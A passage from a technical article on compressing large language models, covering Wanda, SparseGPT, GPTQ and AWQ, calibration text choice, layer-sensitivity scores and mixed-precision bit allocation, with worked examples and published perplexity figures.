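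$$\frac{W_{ij}^2}{1/\lVert X_i\rVert_2^2} = \big(|W_{ij}|\,\lVert X_i\rVert_2\big)^2.$$

This is the square of Wanda's score, and squaring doesn't change the order.

Take an output with weights 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, whose inputs have norms of 1, 5 and 30.

| Weight | Input norm | Wanda score | Squared output error if deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 2.0 | 4.00 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 3.0 | 9.00 |

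Magnitude pruning would delete the 0.1 first, and Wanda would delete the 0.9. Magnitude pruning's choice does 11 times as much damage.

Sun and colleagues cite earlier work showing that in models above roughly 6 billion weights, a few activation channels have values about 100 times larger than typical ones.

Wanda's score approximates SparseGPT's, but its square is also exactly the error from deleting one weight without changing the others. Wanda likewise leaves the remaining weights unchanged when it prunes. The score becomes inexact when many weights are deleted at once, because their errors can add up or cancel.

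Computing Wanda's scores for LLaMA-7B took 0.54 seconds, compared with 203 seconds for SparseGPT. Wanda prunes the layers in order, so the inputs it measures at each layer reflect the pruning of earlier layers.

### The comparison group

A pruning method also has to define which weights it ranks against one another. It can rank all weights in the model together, those in each layer separately, or those that feed each output separately. Sun and colleagues call these sets comparison groups. Wanda uses one group per output. The original papers write each output's weights as a row, so they call this pruning per row, but in the $XW$ notation used here those weights form a column.

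Sun and colleagues removed half the weights of LLaMA-7B using different groups, without correcting the remaining weights. The table gives perplexity on WikiText.

| Weights ranked together | Magnitude | SparseGPT's score | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | 17.29 | 7.91 | 7.95 |
| 128 input channels | 16.82 | 8.02 | 8.12 |
| Same input channel | 8.86 | 8.86 | 8.86 |
| Same output | 13.41 | 7.41 | 7.26 |

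Within one input channel, all three scores give the same ranking, because every weight there multiplies the same input. Comparing weights only within each input channel halves the perplexity of magnitude pruning, so much of the method's harm comes from comparing weights across inputs of different sizes.

Ranking weights per output removes the same share of weights from each output. This is more restrictive than ranking across the whole layer, but it gave better results with all three scores. Sun and colleagues didn't find the same benefit in image classifiers, so the benefit may be specific to language models.

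The experiment did not include whole-model ranking. This ranking would let some layers lose more weights than others, but the scores measure error in each layer's own output, and the same size of error may do more harm in one layer than in another.

Ranking per output also protects Wanda from the rescaling problem in gated MLPs. If an engineer rescales hidden unit B from the earlier example by 4, Wanda's scores for its up-projection weights all quadruple, but their ranking doesn't change because Wanda compares them only with one another. In the down-projection, the weight is a quarter of its old size and its input is four times larger, so its score stays at 0.72. Ranking a whole layer by the same score would lose this protection, because unit B's up-projection weights would then outrank unit A's.

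### Perplexity after removing half the weights

These WikiText perplexities at 50% sparsity come from the original papers, by Frantar and Alistarh for OPT and by Sun and colleagues for LLaMA.

| Model | Unpruned | Magnitude | SparseGPT | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 969 | 11.55 | – |
| OPT-175B | 8.35 | 43,000 | 8.21 | – |
| LLaMA-7B | 5.68 | 17.29 | 7.22 | 7.26 |
| LLaMA-65B | 3.56 | 5.90 | 4.57 | 4.57 |
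| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.12 | 14.89 | 6.51 | 6.42 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 3.12 | 4.98 | 3.98 | 3.98 |

(Sun and colleagues start from 5.12 for LLaMA-2-7B and Das and colleagues from 5.47, so figures from the two papers are not interchangeable.)

Measuring the inputs clearly helps, but correcting the remaining weights adds very little at this sparsity. When Sun and colleagues pruned LLaMA-7B with Wanda, perplexity was 7.26 without corrections and either 7.26 or 7.32 with them, depending on how they were applied. At 70% sparsity, the corrections lowered perplexity from 84.50 to 29.65, still far above the original model's 5.68.

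*AWP* (Liu, Koike-Akino and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar pattern. Its method starts from Wanda's solution and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the output error, keeping the largest ones for each output. On LLaMA-2-7B at 50% sparsity, AWP's perplexity was 6.42, compared with 6.48 in the paper's own run of Wanda. Sun and colleagues had reported 6.42 for Wanda, so this difference means little. At 70% sparsity, AWP's perplexity was 22.10 and Wanda's was 70.04.

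Removing half the weights may be too much for newer models. In *On the Limitations of Language-targeted Pruning* (January 2026), Kurz, Chen and colleagues pruned the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B to 50% sparsity after calibrating on English. Its perplexity on English web text rose from 10.2 to 16.5 with Wanda and to 14.9 with SparseGPT. The increase with Wanda was 62%, compared with 25% for LLaMA-2-7B in the table, although the two experiments used different texts.

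Activation statistics also guide structured pruning. Kinas, Ociepa and colleagues (*Bielik-Minitron-7B*, 2026) cut a Polish language model from 11.04 to 7.35 billion weights with an Nvidia method that computes its scores from activations alone, without using the weights. To rank the channels that run through the whole model, the method averages each channel's absolute activation in every layer, sums the squares of these averages, and removes the channels with the lowest totals. It scores whole blocks by the similarity between their input and output, and a block that changes its input very little is a candidate for removal. Kinas and colleagues then trained the smaller model to imitate the original and recovered about 90% of the original's performance.

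### GPTQ: correcting rounding errors channel by channel

Rounding a weight is a milder form of deletion, since it moves the weight to the nearest allowed value instead of to zero. The Optimal Brain Surgeon formulas still apply if the rounding error replaces the weight in them. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) used these formulas in *GPTQ* to quantize large language models.

GPTQ rounds one input channel at a time, for all outputs at once. (The papers' layout makes this a column.) When it rounds weight $q$ from $w_q$ to $\hat w_q$, it changes the weights that it hasn't rounded yet by

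$$\delta w = -\frac{w_q - \hat w_q}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\,H^{-1}e_q,$$

where $H = 2X^\top X$ covers only weight $q$ and the channels still to come. GPTQ then rounds the next channel from its corrected values, and so on to the end of the matrix.

Suppose two inputs each have a norm of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, both weights are 0.40, and the allowed values are multiples of 0.30. Round-to-nearest rounds both weights to 0.30, and the squared output error is 0.036. GPTQ also rounds the first weight to 0.30, but adds 0.8 × 0.10 to the second, making it 0.48, which rounds to 0.60. The second weight is now further from its original value than under round-to-nearest, but the squared output error is only 0.018.

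An earlier version of the method rounded weights in order of how much error each would add, starting with the smallest. Frantar and colleagues found that a fixed order worked almost as well in large layers. They suggest that the earlier order leaves the difficult weights until the end, when few others remain to compensate for their errors. As with SparseGPT, a fixed order lets all outputs share the same matrices. GPTQ also calculates the necessary parts of the inverses in advance, which prevents numerical errors from building up, and delays most corrections until it has finished a block of 128 channels. GPTQ quantized OPT-175B in about four hours.

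GPTQ doesn't choose which weights to protect, since every weight gets the same number of bits. The input statistics only determine how the later weights move. This was still enough to keep OPT-175B usable at 3 bits, as WikiText perplexities show:

| Model | 16 bits | 4 bits, round-to-nearest | 4 bits, GPTQ | 3 bits, round-to-nearest | 3 bits, GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.10 | 11.39 | 5,800 | 14.86 |
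| OPT-175B | 8.34 | 10.54 | 8.37 | 7,300 | 8.68 |

These versions use a single scale for all the weights that feed an output, so round-to-nearest does much worse here at 3 bits than in the AWQ experiments, which use a separate scale for every 128 weights. GPTQ also benefits from smaller groups. With groups of 128, its 3-bit OPT-175B reached a perplexity of 8.45.

GPTQ remains a common point of comparison, for example in *G²PTQ* (2026), a paper on another method of correcting quantization errors.

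### AWQ: enlarging channels before rounding

Lin and colleagues almost restored quantized OPT-6.7B to its original performance by keeping the 1% of channels with the largest activations at 16 bits. But mixing two number formats in one matrix is difficult to implement and slows down the hardware, so they looked for a way to protect the same channels while storing every weight in the same number of bits.

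AWQ multiplies a channel's weights by a factor $s$ before rounding and divides its input by $s$ when the model runs. Without rounding, this would change nothing. With a scale of $\Delta$, the error that one weight causes in the output goes from

$$\Delta\cdot r\cdot x \quad\text{to}\quad \Delta'\cdot r'\cdot\frac{x}{s},$$

where $r$ and $r'$ are the distances to the nearest whole number, about 0.25 on average in both cases, and $\Delta'$ is the scale after multiplication. If the enlarged weight is still smaller than the largest one in its group, the scale stays the same and the expected error shrinks by a factor of $s$. Converters can usually fold the division into the preceding operation, so it needn't slow the model down.

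The earlier rounding example shows why $s$ should not be too large. The weights were 0.20, −0.35, 0.08 and 0.90, their inputs were 1, 1, 10 and 1, and the exact output was 1.55. Most of the error came from the weight of 0.08.

| Factor on the third weight | Scale | Value the model uses for 0.08 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.075 | 1.65 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.08 | 1.23 |

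With a factor of 16, the third weight becomes 1.28 and is now the largest in the group. Its value is exact, but the grid is coarser for the other three.

Lin and colleagues saw the same effect when they scaled up the top 1% of channels in OPT-6.7B before rounding to 3 bits. Perplexity fell from 23.54 without scaling to 12.87 at a factor of 1.25 and 11.92 at 2, but rose to 12.36 at 4. The factor of 2 changed the quantization scale in 8.2% of groups, and the factor of 4 changed it in 21.2%.

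The complete method therefore searches for suitable factors in each layer. It sets

$$s_i = a_i^{\alpha},$$

where $a_i$ is the average absolute input in channel $i$, and tries values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. At 0 there is no scaling, and at 1 the factors are proportional to the inputs. The method keeps the $\alpha$ with the smallest error in the layer's output. This gave OPT-6.7B a perplexity of 11.39, the same as keeping 1% of its channels at 16 bits. On OPT-13B it gave 10.56, slightly worse than the 10.43 with 16-bit channels.

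In 2025, Liu and colleagues compared GPTQ and AWQ on Llama-3.1-8B with a group size of 128. At 4 bits, perplexity was 9.95 with GPTQ and 6.64 with AWQ. At 3 bits, it was 12.54 with GPTQ and 8.14 with AWQ. Settings may explain part of this gap, because Lin and colleagues report that GPTQ needs a different channel order to work on some models. At 2 bits, both methods failed, with perplexities in the thousands or higher.

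### Choosing the calibration text

All these scores depend on which texts the engineer runs through the model. SparseGPT, GPTQ and Wanda each used 128 passages from C4, a collection of web pages. For SparseGPT and GPTQ, each passage was 2,048 tokens long, or about 262,000 tokens per method. Frantar and his co-authors chose general web text to avoid using examples from the test tasks.

Wanda needs very little text. Its perplexity on LLaMA-7B was 7.26 with 128 passages and 7.66 with one. SparseGPT's perplexity rose more when Sun and colleagues reduced the number of passages, probably because it has more to estimate. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, Wanda needs 4,096 norms, while SparseGPT needs to invert a matrix with nearly 17 million entries. With a single passage of 2,048 tokens, that matrix is invertible only because SparseGPT adds a constant to its diagonal.

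The subject matter of the calibration text can also matter. In Patodiya's experiment, a programming model solved more tasks when calibrated on Python instead of Wikipedia. Lin and colleagues argue that GPTQ is more sensitive to the choice of calibration text than AWQ, because GPTQ fits its corrections to that text, while AWQ uses only average input sizes and a search over one number per layer.

The calibration language has a much larger effect on perplexity. Kurz and colleagues pruned Llama 3 8B to 50% sparsity after calibrating on each of seven languages. The table compares calibrating on English with calibrating on the test language.

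| Test language | Unpruned | Wanda, English text | Wanda, same language | SparseGPT, English text | SparseGPT, same language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 10.7 | 19.3 | 16.8 | 17.0 | 13.6 |
| Arabic | 13.7 | 44.5 | 30.1 | 39.8 | 19.1 |
| Chinese | 14.2 | 35.6 | 31.6 | 32.4 | 22.3 |
| Swahili | 11.6 | 42.1 | 28.7 | 33.6 | 16.1 |

Matching the language helped SparseGPT more than Wanda in every row. This fits Lin and colleagues' argument, since SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to suit the calibration text.

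Lower perplexity did not reliably lead to more accurate answers. With SparseGPT, calibrating on Chinese gave a perplexity of 22.3 on Chinese text, while calibrating on Russian gave 32.3. But on the Chinese questions in Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test, the model calibrated on Chinese scored 27.7%, close to guessing, while the one calibrated on Russian scored 45.4%. Across the tasks, calibrating on text in the test language gave the best accuracy in 58.3% of comparisons for Llama 3 8B and 45.8% for Aya 23 8B, a model trained for multilingual use. Kurz and colleagues found similar results when they quantized Llama 3 8B with GPTQ.

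Calibrating on a mixture of languages may be safer for a model with multilingual users. With the same total number of passages, SparseGPT scored higher on Belebele when calibrated on all seven languages than when calibrated on English alone. This held in all six languages tested, including English (69.6% against 60.5%). However, a mixture of English and Russian did poorly on most tasks.

There is less evidence about chat format. A chat model normally receives text with markers that separate the user's turns from its own, and these could change the size of its activations. Kurz and colleagues used instruction-tuned models but calibrated them on plain web text, as the original methods did, so their results can't show whether calibrating on formatted conversations would protect different weights. An engineer compressing a chat model can test this by calibrating two builds on the same texts,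 one with chat markers and one without, and comparing them. A similar comparison can show whether adding safety texts helps.

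## Scoring parts of the model by the change in perplexity

A perplexity score measures the damage at the model's final output. Activation-aware scores measure the error in one layer's output, and a small error there doesn't guarantee good predictions. In *From Attention Sensitivity to Layer Role*, HosseinpourFardi, Alihadi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the first block of a quantized Mistral-7B to match the original block's attention more closely. The block's error fell by a factor of 4.6, but the model's perplexity rose from 7.37 to 239.52.

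### Altering one layer at a time

The direct procedure needs only a reference text and a way to quantize or remove a single layer:

1. Measure the original model's perplexity on the text.
2. Quantize one layer to a candidate bit-width and leave the rest intact.
3. Measure perplexity again and record the change.
4. Restore the layer, then repeat for every other bit-width and layer.

It is often convenient to record the change in the logarithm of perplexity,

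$$\Delta_l = \ln \text{PPL}_l - \ln \text{PPL}_{\text{original}},$$

which is the change in the average negative log-likelihood per token. Its unit is the nat. A rise of 0.09 nats multiplies perplexity by $e^{0.09} \approx 1.094$, so a perplexity of 8 becomes 8.75. Both versions of the score rank the layers identically.

With $L$ layers and $B$ candidate bit-widths, the procedure takes $L \times B + 1$ evaluations. A model with 32 blocks and three candidate widths needs 97. Scoring the seven matrices in each block separately raises this to 673. At one minute per evaluation, that takes about 11 hours, while testing 7 billion weights individually would take about 13,000 years. Engineers therefore measure the effect of large parts directly and estimate it for small ones.

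### Removing whole blocks

The same procedure can rank blocks for depth pruning. *Shortened LLaMA* (2024) removes each block in turn, measures perplexity, and prunes the blocks whose removal raised it the least. It prunes them all at once, so a 32-block model needs only 33 evaluations. The first and last blocks are kept because removing them harms the model too much.

Two blocks may perform similar functions, so the model can lose either one but not both. SLEB, another pruning method, accounts for this by removing one block at a time and measuring the remaining blocks again after each removal, as *BUDDY* (2026) describes. Removing 7 of 32 blocks this way takes 32 + 31 + … + 26 = 203 evaluations of candidate models. Even so, *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) notes that SLEB's performance drops noticeably at higher pruning rates.

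Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, proposed a much cheaper score called Block Influence. It compares the list of numbers for each token before and after a block:

$$\text{BI}_i = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\frac{x_{i,t}^\top x_{i+1,t}}{\lVert x_{i,t}\rVert_2\,\lVert x_{i+1,t}\rVert_2}\right].$$

Here $x_{i,t}$ is the input to block $i$ for token $t$, and $x_{i+1,t}$ is the output. The fraction is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. If a block turns (3, 4) into (4, 3), the similarity is 24/25 and the score is 0.04. If it turns (3, 4) into (6, 8), the score is zero, even though every number has doubled. One run over the calibration texts scores every block, and ShortGPT removes the blocks with the lowest scores.

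Block Influence correlates positively with the perplexity after removing each block, but it doesn't measure the effect on predictions directly. That effect can depend heavily on which part of the model is removed. In Men and colleagues' test, deleting the last block of Llama-2-7B raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37, deleting only that block's MLP raised it to 12.35, and deleting only its attention raised it to 7.65. Men and colleagues suggest that the final MLP works together with the step that converts the model's internal numbers into token probabilities.

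They then removed 27.1% of Llama-2-7B's weights using Block Influence. The average score on 13 benchmarks fell from 47.78 to 41.24, but the losses were very uneven. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell only from 45.39 to 43.96, while the score on XSum, which requires the model to write summaries, fell from 19.40 to 0.67.

On the newer LLaMA-3.1-8B, removing 7 of 32 blocks with ShortGPT lowered average accuracy on nine question sets from 67.79% to 57.10%, according to *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* (2026).

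### Estimating the change from gradients

For smaller parts, an engineer can estimate the change in loss without altering the model, using the expansion behind Optimal Brain Damage:

$$\Delta L \approx g^\top \Delta w + \tfrac12\,\Delta w^\top H\,\Delta w.$$

Here the loss $L$ is the logarithm of perplexity, the gradient $g$ contains the slopes, and $H$ contains the curvatures. One forward and one backward pass over a text give the slope for every weight.

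Deleting weight $i$ means $\Delta w_i = -w_i$. Keeping only the first term gives the score

$$S_i = |w_i\,g_i|.$$

Pruning papers call this a first-order Taylor score, or SNIP, after a method for pruning networks before training. For quantization, the rounding error replaces the weight. LLM-MQ, a mixed-precision method that Zhang and colleagues used as a baseline, multiplies each weight's rounding error by the weight's gradient, adds up the products within each matrix and takes the absolute value of the sum. A layer's score is the average over its matrices.

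In a linear layer, this score is closely related to Wanda. For one token, the gradient of the weight from input $i$ to output $j$ is $x_i \cdot \partial L/\partial y_j$, so the score for deleting it is

$$|W_{ij}|\;|x_i|\;\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial y_j}\right|.$$

Wanda uses the weight and the size of its input. The third factor is how strongly the model's loss depends on the output. *ScaleBITS* (Li, Chou and colleagues, 2026) uses the corresponding formula for rounding errors to explain why sensitive weights cluster in a few rows and columns of a matrix. Scores based only on inputs can reveal clusters among the input channels but not among the output channels.

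The first-order score can understate a weight's effect in a well-trained model because the gradients for different texts tend to cancel. Suppose a weight of 0.1 has a gradient of 2 on one text and −2 on another. The average gradient is zero, so the score is zero, although changing the weight affects both texts. Taking absolute values before averaging gives a score of 0.2 instead.

The second term of the expansion also avoids the cancellation, but computing all the curvatures would take too long. The Fisher score replaces each weight's curvature with its average squared gradient:

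$$F_{ii} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_i}\right)^2\right], \qquad S_i = \tfrac12 F_{ii}\,\Delta w_i^2.$$

Here $\ell = -\ln p(y)$ is the loss on a single token. Differentiating it twice gives

$$\frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial w_i^2} = \left(\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_i}\right)^2 - \frac{1}{p(y)}\frac{\partial^2 p(y)}{\partial w_i^2}.$$

If the tokens come from the model's own distribution, the last term averages to $\sum_y \partial^2 p(y)/\partial w_i^2$. This sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. The average curvature therefore equals the average squared gradient. With ordinary text the equality is only approximate. In the example above, $F_{ii}$ is 4, so deleting the weight increases the loss by an estimated $\tfrac12 \times 4 \times 0.1^2 = 0.02$.

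These scores need a backward pass, and storing one gradient per weight takes as much memory as the model itself if both use 16 bits. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoid both gradients and repeated perplexity tests in *Exploring Layer-wise Information Effectiveness for Post-Training Quantization in Small Language Models*. They run a text through a layer's trained weights and through random ones, then compare the number of patterns in the two sets of outputs. Across several small models, removing a layer tended to raise perplexity more when training had reduced this number more, with a rank correlation above 0.8.

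### Measuring the change in predictions instead

Perplexity uses only the probability of the token that actually came next, so it can improve even when compression has moved the model's predictions away from the original's. Suppose the original model gives three possible tokens the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a compressed copy gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the second token comes next, the copy's loss is 0.41 nats lower than the original's.

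The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares all the probabilities:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

where $p$ comes from the original model and $q$ from the copy. In this example it is 0.027 nats, whichever token comes next. Averaged over many positions in a text, it can replace the change in perplexity as a layer's score. It takes the same number of runs as the direct procedure and requires the original model's probabilities.

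The two measures coincide on text sampled from the original model. There, the copy's expected loss is the original's plus the divergence, so

$$\text{PPL}(q) = \text{PPL}(p)\,e^{D_{\text{KL}}(p \Vert q)}.$$

On text by human authors they can differ.

Kong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *A KL Lens on Quantization*, tested how well KL ranks layers. They quantized one layer at a time to 8 bits in six models and compared each score's ranking of the layers with the ranking by perplexity. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. KL computed in one direction averaged 0.79, compared with 0.71 for a score based on the error in the model's raw outputs.

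There are reasons to be cautious about this result. By their description, the successful direction is $D_{\text{KL}}(q \Vert p)$, the reverse of the one in the formula, which averaged −0.13. They argue that quantization mainly gives probability to tokens that are unlikely under the original model, which the reverse direction penalizes more. But they also report a $\tau$ of −0.06 for the change in cross-entropy. On the same text, cross-entropy is the logarithm of perplexity, so the two should rank the layers identically. Also, all the models were either Mamba models, which process text through a running state instead of attention, or hybrids of the two designs.

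Their KL scores did produce good compressed models. Mamba-130M had a perplexity of 21.59 at 16 bits and 25.32 with all layers at 8 bits. A mixed-precision version built using the KL scores reached 21.61 with a file size of 136 MB, compared with 126 MB for the 8-bit version.

HosseinpourFardi and colleagues quantized only the MLP matrices of GPT-2, an ordinary transformer with 124 million parameters, to an average of 3 bits. Perplexity was 53.71 with equal precision throughout, 46.15 with precision allocated by measured KL scores, and 120.70 with precision allocated by scores estimated from curvature. At 4 bits, allocating by KL scores did no better than equal precision.

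### Turning scores into a bit allocation

Suppose a model has four layers of equal size, A to D, all stored at 4 bits, but the memory budget means only two can stay at 4 bits. An engineer lowers each layer to 3 bits in turn and measures the rise in log-perplexity on ordinary text.

| Layer | Cost of going to 3 bits, in nats | Bits assigned |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.09 | 4 |
| B | 0.05 | 4 |
| C | 0.02 | 3 |
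| D | 0.01 | 3 |

Protecting A and B leaves a predicted loss increase of 0.03 nats, which raises perplexity from 8 to about 8.24. Protecting C and D instead would leave an increase of 0.14 nats and raise perplexity to 9.20. Scoring the parts by how many refusals the model loses could rank them differently and change which ones to protect.

A greedy method makes the best available upgrade at each step. It starts with all layers at 3 bits, raises A to 4, then raises B, and stops when it has used up the bit budget. This finds the best allocation when the layers are the same size and the total increase in perplexity is the sum of the increases from each layer.

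A greedy method can fail when the parts differ in size. Suppose A has two units of weights, B, C and D have one each, and the budget allows upgrading two units. Upgrading A saves 0.09 nats, or 0.045 per unit, while upgrading B saves 0.05 per unit. If the method ranks parts by savings per unit, it picks B first. A no longer fits, so the method adds C and saves 0.07 nats in total, less than the 0.09 from upgrading A alone.

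This is a knapsack problem, which means choosing the most valuable set of items that fits within a size limit. Dynamic programming or an integer program can solve it without checking every combination, of which there are about $1.9 \times 10^{15}$ for 32 layers with three possible widths. *SaturQ* (Hill, 2026) describes Nvidia's AutoQuantize as combining gradient-based scores with a linear program. However, a better solver may not help much. On Mistral-7B, HosseinpourFardi and colleagues could not distinguish the results of a greedy method from those of a more thorough one, but changing the scores made a difference.

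Search methods test complete allocations instead of adding up layer scores. EvoPress, for example, varies an allocation, measures each resulting compressed model and keeps the better allocations. *WINDQuant* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) trains a small neural network to choose the bit-widths. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the network makes about 3,584 choices, each with seven options, and its training signal depends partly on the quantized model's perplexity on 64 short samples. One hundred rounds took tens of hours on a single Nvidia H200 processor.

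### When the costs do not add up

The increases in log perplexity from lowering C and D separately may not add up to the increase from lowering both. D receives C's output, so it may amplify C's error or partly cancel it, as *All for 1-Bit* (2026) explains. If lowering both raises log perplexity by 0.12 nats instead of 0.03, protecting A and C may be better than protecting A and B. The predicted increase when A and C are protected is 0.06 nats, which an engineer can check by measuring that combination too.

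Depth pruning has the same problem. *One-for-All Pruning* (2025) cites EvoPress's finding that keeping blocks with a higher total importance score does not necessarily give a better model.

Hill measured how the damage from quantizing several layers combines by testing all 256 choices of which layers to quantize among eight consecutive ones. The quantized layers used 4 bits for both weights and activations. In Qwen3-0.6B, quantizing one layer raised the loss by 0.183 nats on average, but quantizing a second added only 0.022. In Llama-3.2-3B, the first added 0.016 and the second 0.013. The damage was therefore far from additive in Qwen3-0.6B and fairly close to additive in Llama-3.2-3B.

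Hill's model of this saturation assumes that total damage has a ceiling $c$ and that each layer uses up a fixed share $a_i$ of the remaining room:

$$f(S) = c\left(1 - \prod_{i\in S}(1-a_i)\right).$$

With a ceiling of 0.20 nats, two layers that each do 0.10 nats of damage alone would do 0.15 together. The model can't represent layers whose combined damage is more than the sum of their separate damage, like C and D in the example.

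Measuring the damage from quantizing each part separately overestimates it by a factor that varies between parts, which can change their ranking. Hill compared these separate measurements for 24 parts with the parts' Shapley values, which average the extra damage from quantizing a part over all possible orders. The separate measurements added up to 5.9 times the total of the Shapley values in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 3.5 times in Qwen3-32B. The rank correlation between the two was only 0.15 in the first model and 0.63 in the second, although noise in the Shapley estimates lowers both figures.

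This problem is much smaller when only the weights are quantized, as in most model files for home computers. In Hill's tests on three other Qwen models, adding up the damage from quantizing each part separately predicted the total damage from 4-bit weights with a median error of 7–21%. For 4-bit activations, the median error was 35–283%.

Interactions can also matter for weights at very low precision. *IMPQ* (Zhao, Derakhshan and colleagues, 2025) starts with every layer at 4 bits and lowers the layers to 2 bits one by one in random order, recording the rise in loss at each step. It averages over many orders to estimate each layer's Shapley value and uses the variation between orders to estimate how pairs of layers interact. It then sets each layer's precision with an integer program. At an average of 3.5 to 3.99 bits, Llama-3.2-3B had a perplexity of 17.08 with IMPQ and 24.84 with ZD, a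 weight-only score based on the share of large weights. Below 2.5 bits, the gaps were larger, but the models were too damaged to be very useful. Gemma-2-2B had a perplexity of 234 with IMPQ and 1,120 with a gradient-based score.

A sum of scores can also fail to predict a sudden rise in perplexity. HosseinpourFardi and colleagues used curvature scores to choose bit-widths for GPT-2's attention matrices. At an average of exactly 3 bits, their allocation gave a perplexity of 86.36, compared with 38.35 when every layer had 3 bits. Any unequal allocation with that average must put at least one layer at 2 bits, and the scores greatly underestimated the resulting damage. Requiring at least 3 bits in every layer prevents such sudden rises.

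### Measuring around the quantized model

The direct procedure measures how perplexity changes when one layer loses precision and all others stay intact. With a tight budget, most layers will lose precision, so it is often more relevant to measure how much restoring each layer's precision would lower perplexity.

Li and colleagues quantized Gemma2-9B to 3 bits, restored one layer at a time to 16 bits and measured how much the loss fell. They then checked whether scores that need less compute could predict the ranking of the layers. First-order scores with gradients from the full-precision model produced no meaningful ranking, and two curvature-based scores also failed. The first-order score ranked the layers correctly when it used gradients from the quantized model, though it overestimated the size of the effects. The quantized model is no longer at a minimum of the loss, so its gradients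 are larger and more informative.

Their method, ScaleBITS, divides the matrices into rectangles of 64 by 128 weights and searches as follows:

1. Set every rectangle to the whole number of bits just below the budget.
2. Compute the gradients of the current quantized model.
3. Add a bit to the most sensitive rectangles. Once the budget is full, also take a bit from an equal number of the least sensitive ones.
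4. If an exchange raises the loss on the current sample of text, undo it and make the next exchange smaller.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the exchanges become very small.

A standard greedy search over Llama-3-8B would change one rectangle at a time and take an estimated 10 billion hours. ScaleBITS needed 16 to 36 rounds and at most an hour. With simple round-to-nearest quantization, it gave these WikiText-2 perplexities:

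| Model and average bits | Equal bits, round-to-nearest | Equal bits, GPTQ | ScaleBITS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, 3.1 bits | 6.20 | 5.67 | 5.52 |
| Llama-2-7B, 2.1 bits | about 5,000 | 16.69 | 7.49 |
| Llama-3-8B, 3.1 bits | 10.91 | 6.92 | 6.63 |
| Llama-3-8B, 2.1 bits | about 300,000 | 340 | 11.80 |

At 16 bits, the perplexities were 5.12 and 5.54. Choosing where the bits go helped more than GPTQ's corrections, especially near 2 bits. Still, at 2.1 bits, Llama-3-8B's perplexity more than doubled, and its MMLU accuracy fell from 65.34% to 39.36%.

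Hill's results also suggest that the point at which a layer's cost is measured matters. SaturQ moves all layers gradually from their original outputs to their quantized ones and averages each layer's gradient-based cost along the way. On Qwen3-30B-A3B at an average of 5 bits, the KL divergence was 0.0357 with AutoQuantize, which measures costs around the full-precision model, and 0.0302 with SaturQ. A version of SaturQ that added up the averaged costs without the saturation formula reached 0.0314, so most of the improvement came from measuring the costs differently. Hill did not show that the lower divergence made answers more accurate, and low divergence or perplexity does not guarantee good reasoning.

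### Different models and different texts

An allocation that works for one model may not suit another. In *MXSens*, Harma, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) quantized one layer at a time and measured the error in the model's final output. The most sensitive layers were the early ones in LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, but the middle ones in Qwen1.5-7B. Li and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, unlike Gemma2-9B, had unusually sensitive layers near the beginning, the end or both. Xiao and colleagues found that sensitivity profiles were similar within a model family but differed between families.

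Some patterns transfer partly between models. In GPT-2, the measured KL scores ranked the matrix that widens the MLP above the one that narrows it, regardless of the block. HosseinpourFardi and colleagues turned this into a rule for Mistral-7B, giving the gate and up projections one extra bit and the down-projection one bit less. With a minimum of 3 bits per matrix, the rule reached a perplexity of 6.93 at an average of 4.5 bits, compared with 7.16 for curvature scores. At 3.5 bits, the curvature scores gave the lower perplexity, 7.51 compared with 7.88. Without the minimum, the rule put 30 of the 32 down-projections at 2 bits, and perplexity rose to 32.33.

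The reference text can also affect which parts seem important. Xiao and colleagues removed blocks from Qwen3 models, measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles, web pages, instructions and chat conversations, and got similar profiles from all four. *Prompt-based Depth Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) found larger differences with a method that chooses seven blocks of LLaMA-3.1-8B to remove for each prompt. The method removed block 4 for over 80% of prompts from ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but for less than 40% of those from PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning. These results may be compatible, since a score averaged over long, varied texts can miss what a specific task needs.

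Perplexity depends heavily on the text and on how the evaluator splits it into windows. In HosseinpourFardi and colleagues' attention experiments, unquantized Mistral-7B had a perplexity of 4.82 on WikiText-2 and 7.49 on C4. In their full-model experiments, the same unquantized model had a perplexity of 6.64 on WikiText-2. They warn that figures from different experiments in the paper are not comparable.

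Tokens near the start of a window are harder to predict because they have little text before them, and shorter windows contain a larger share of these tokens. Window length probably explains much of the 0.35 difference noted earlier between published perplexities for the unpruned Llama-2-7B. Li and colleagues, who got the lower figure, used windows of 4,096 tokens. The difference is nearly as large as the 0.40 increase in perplexity from compressing the model to 3.1 bits with ScaleBITS. An engineer therefore has to use the same text, tokenizer and windows for every layer and bit-width.

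## Why perplexity can hold steady while other behaviour changes

Perplexity depends on the average loss over every token in a text, so a large change in the loss on a few tokens can have little effect on it. Suppose one token in 10,000 belongs to a refusal, and compression raises the loss on that token by 3 nats and leaves the rest unchanged. The mean loss rises by 3/10,000 = 0.0003 nats, and a perplexity of 10 becomes $10 \times e^{0.0003} = 10.003$.

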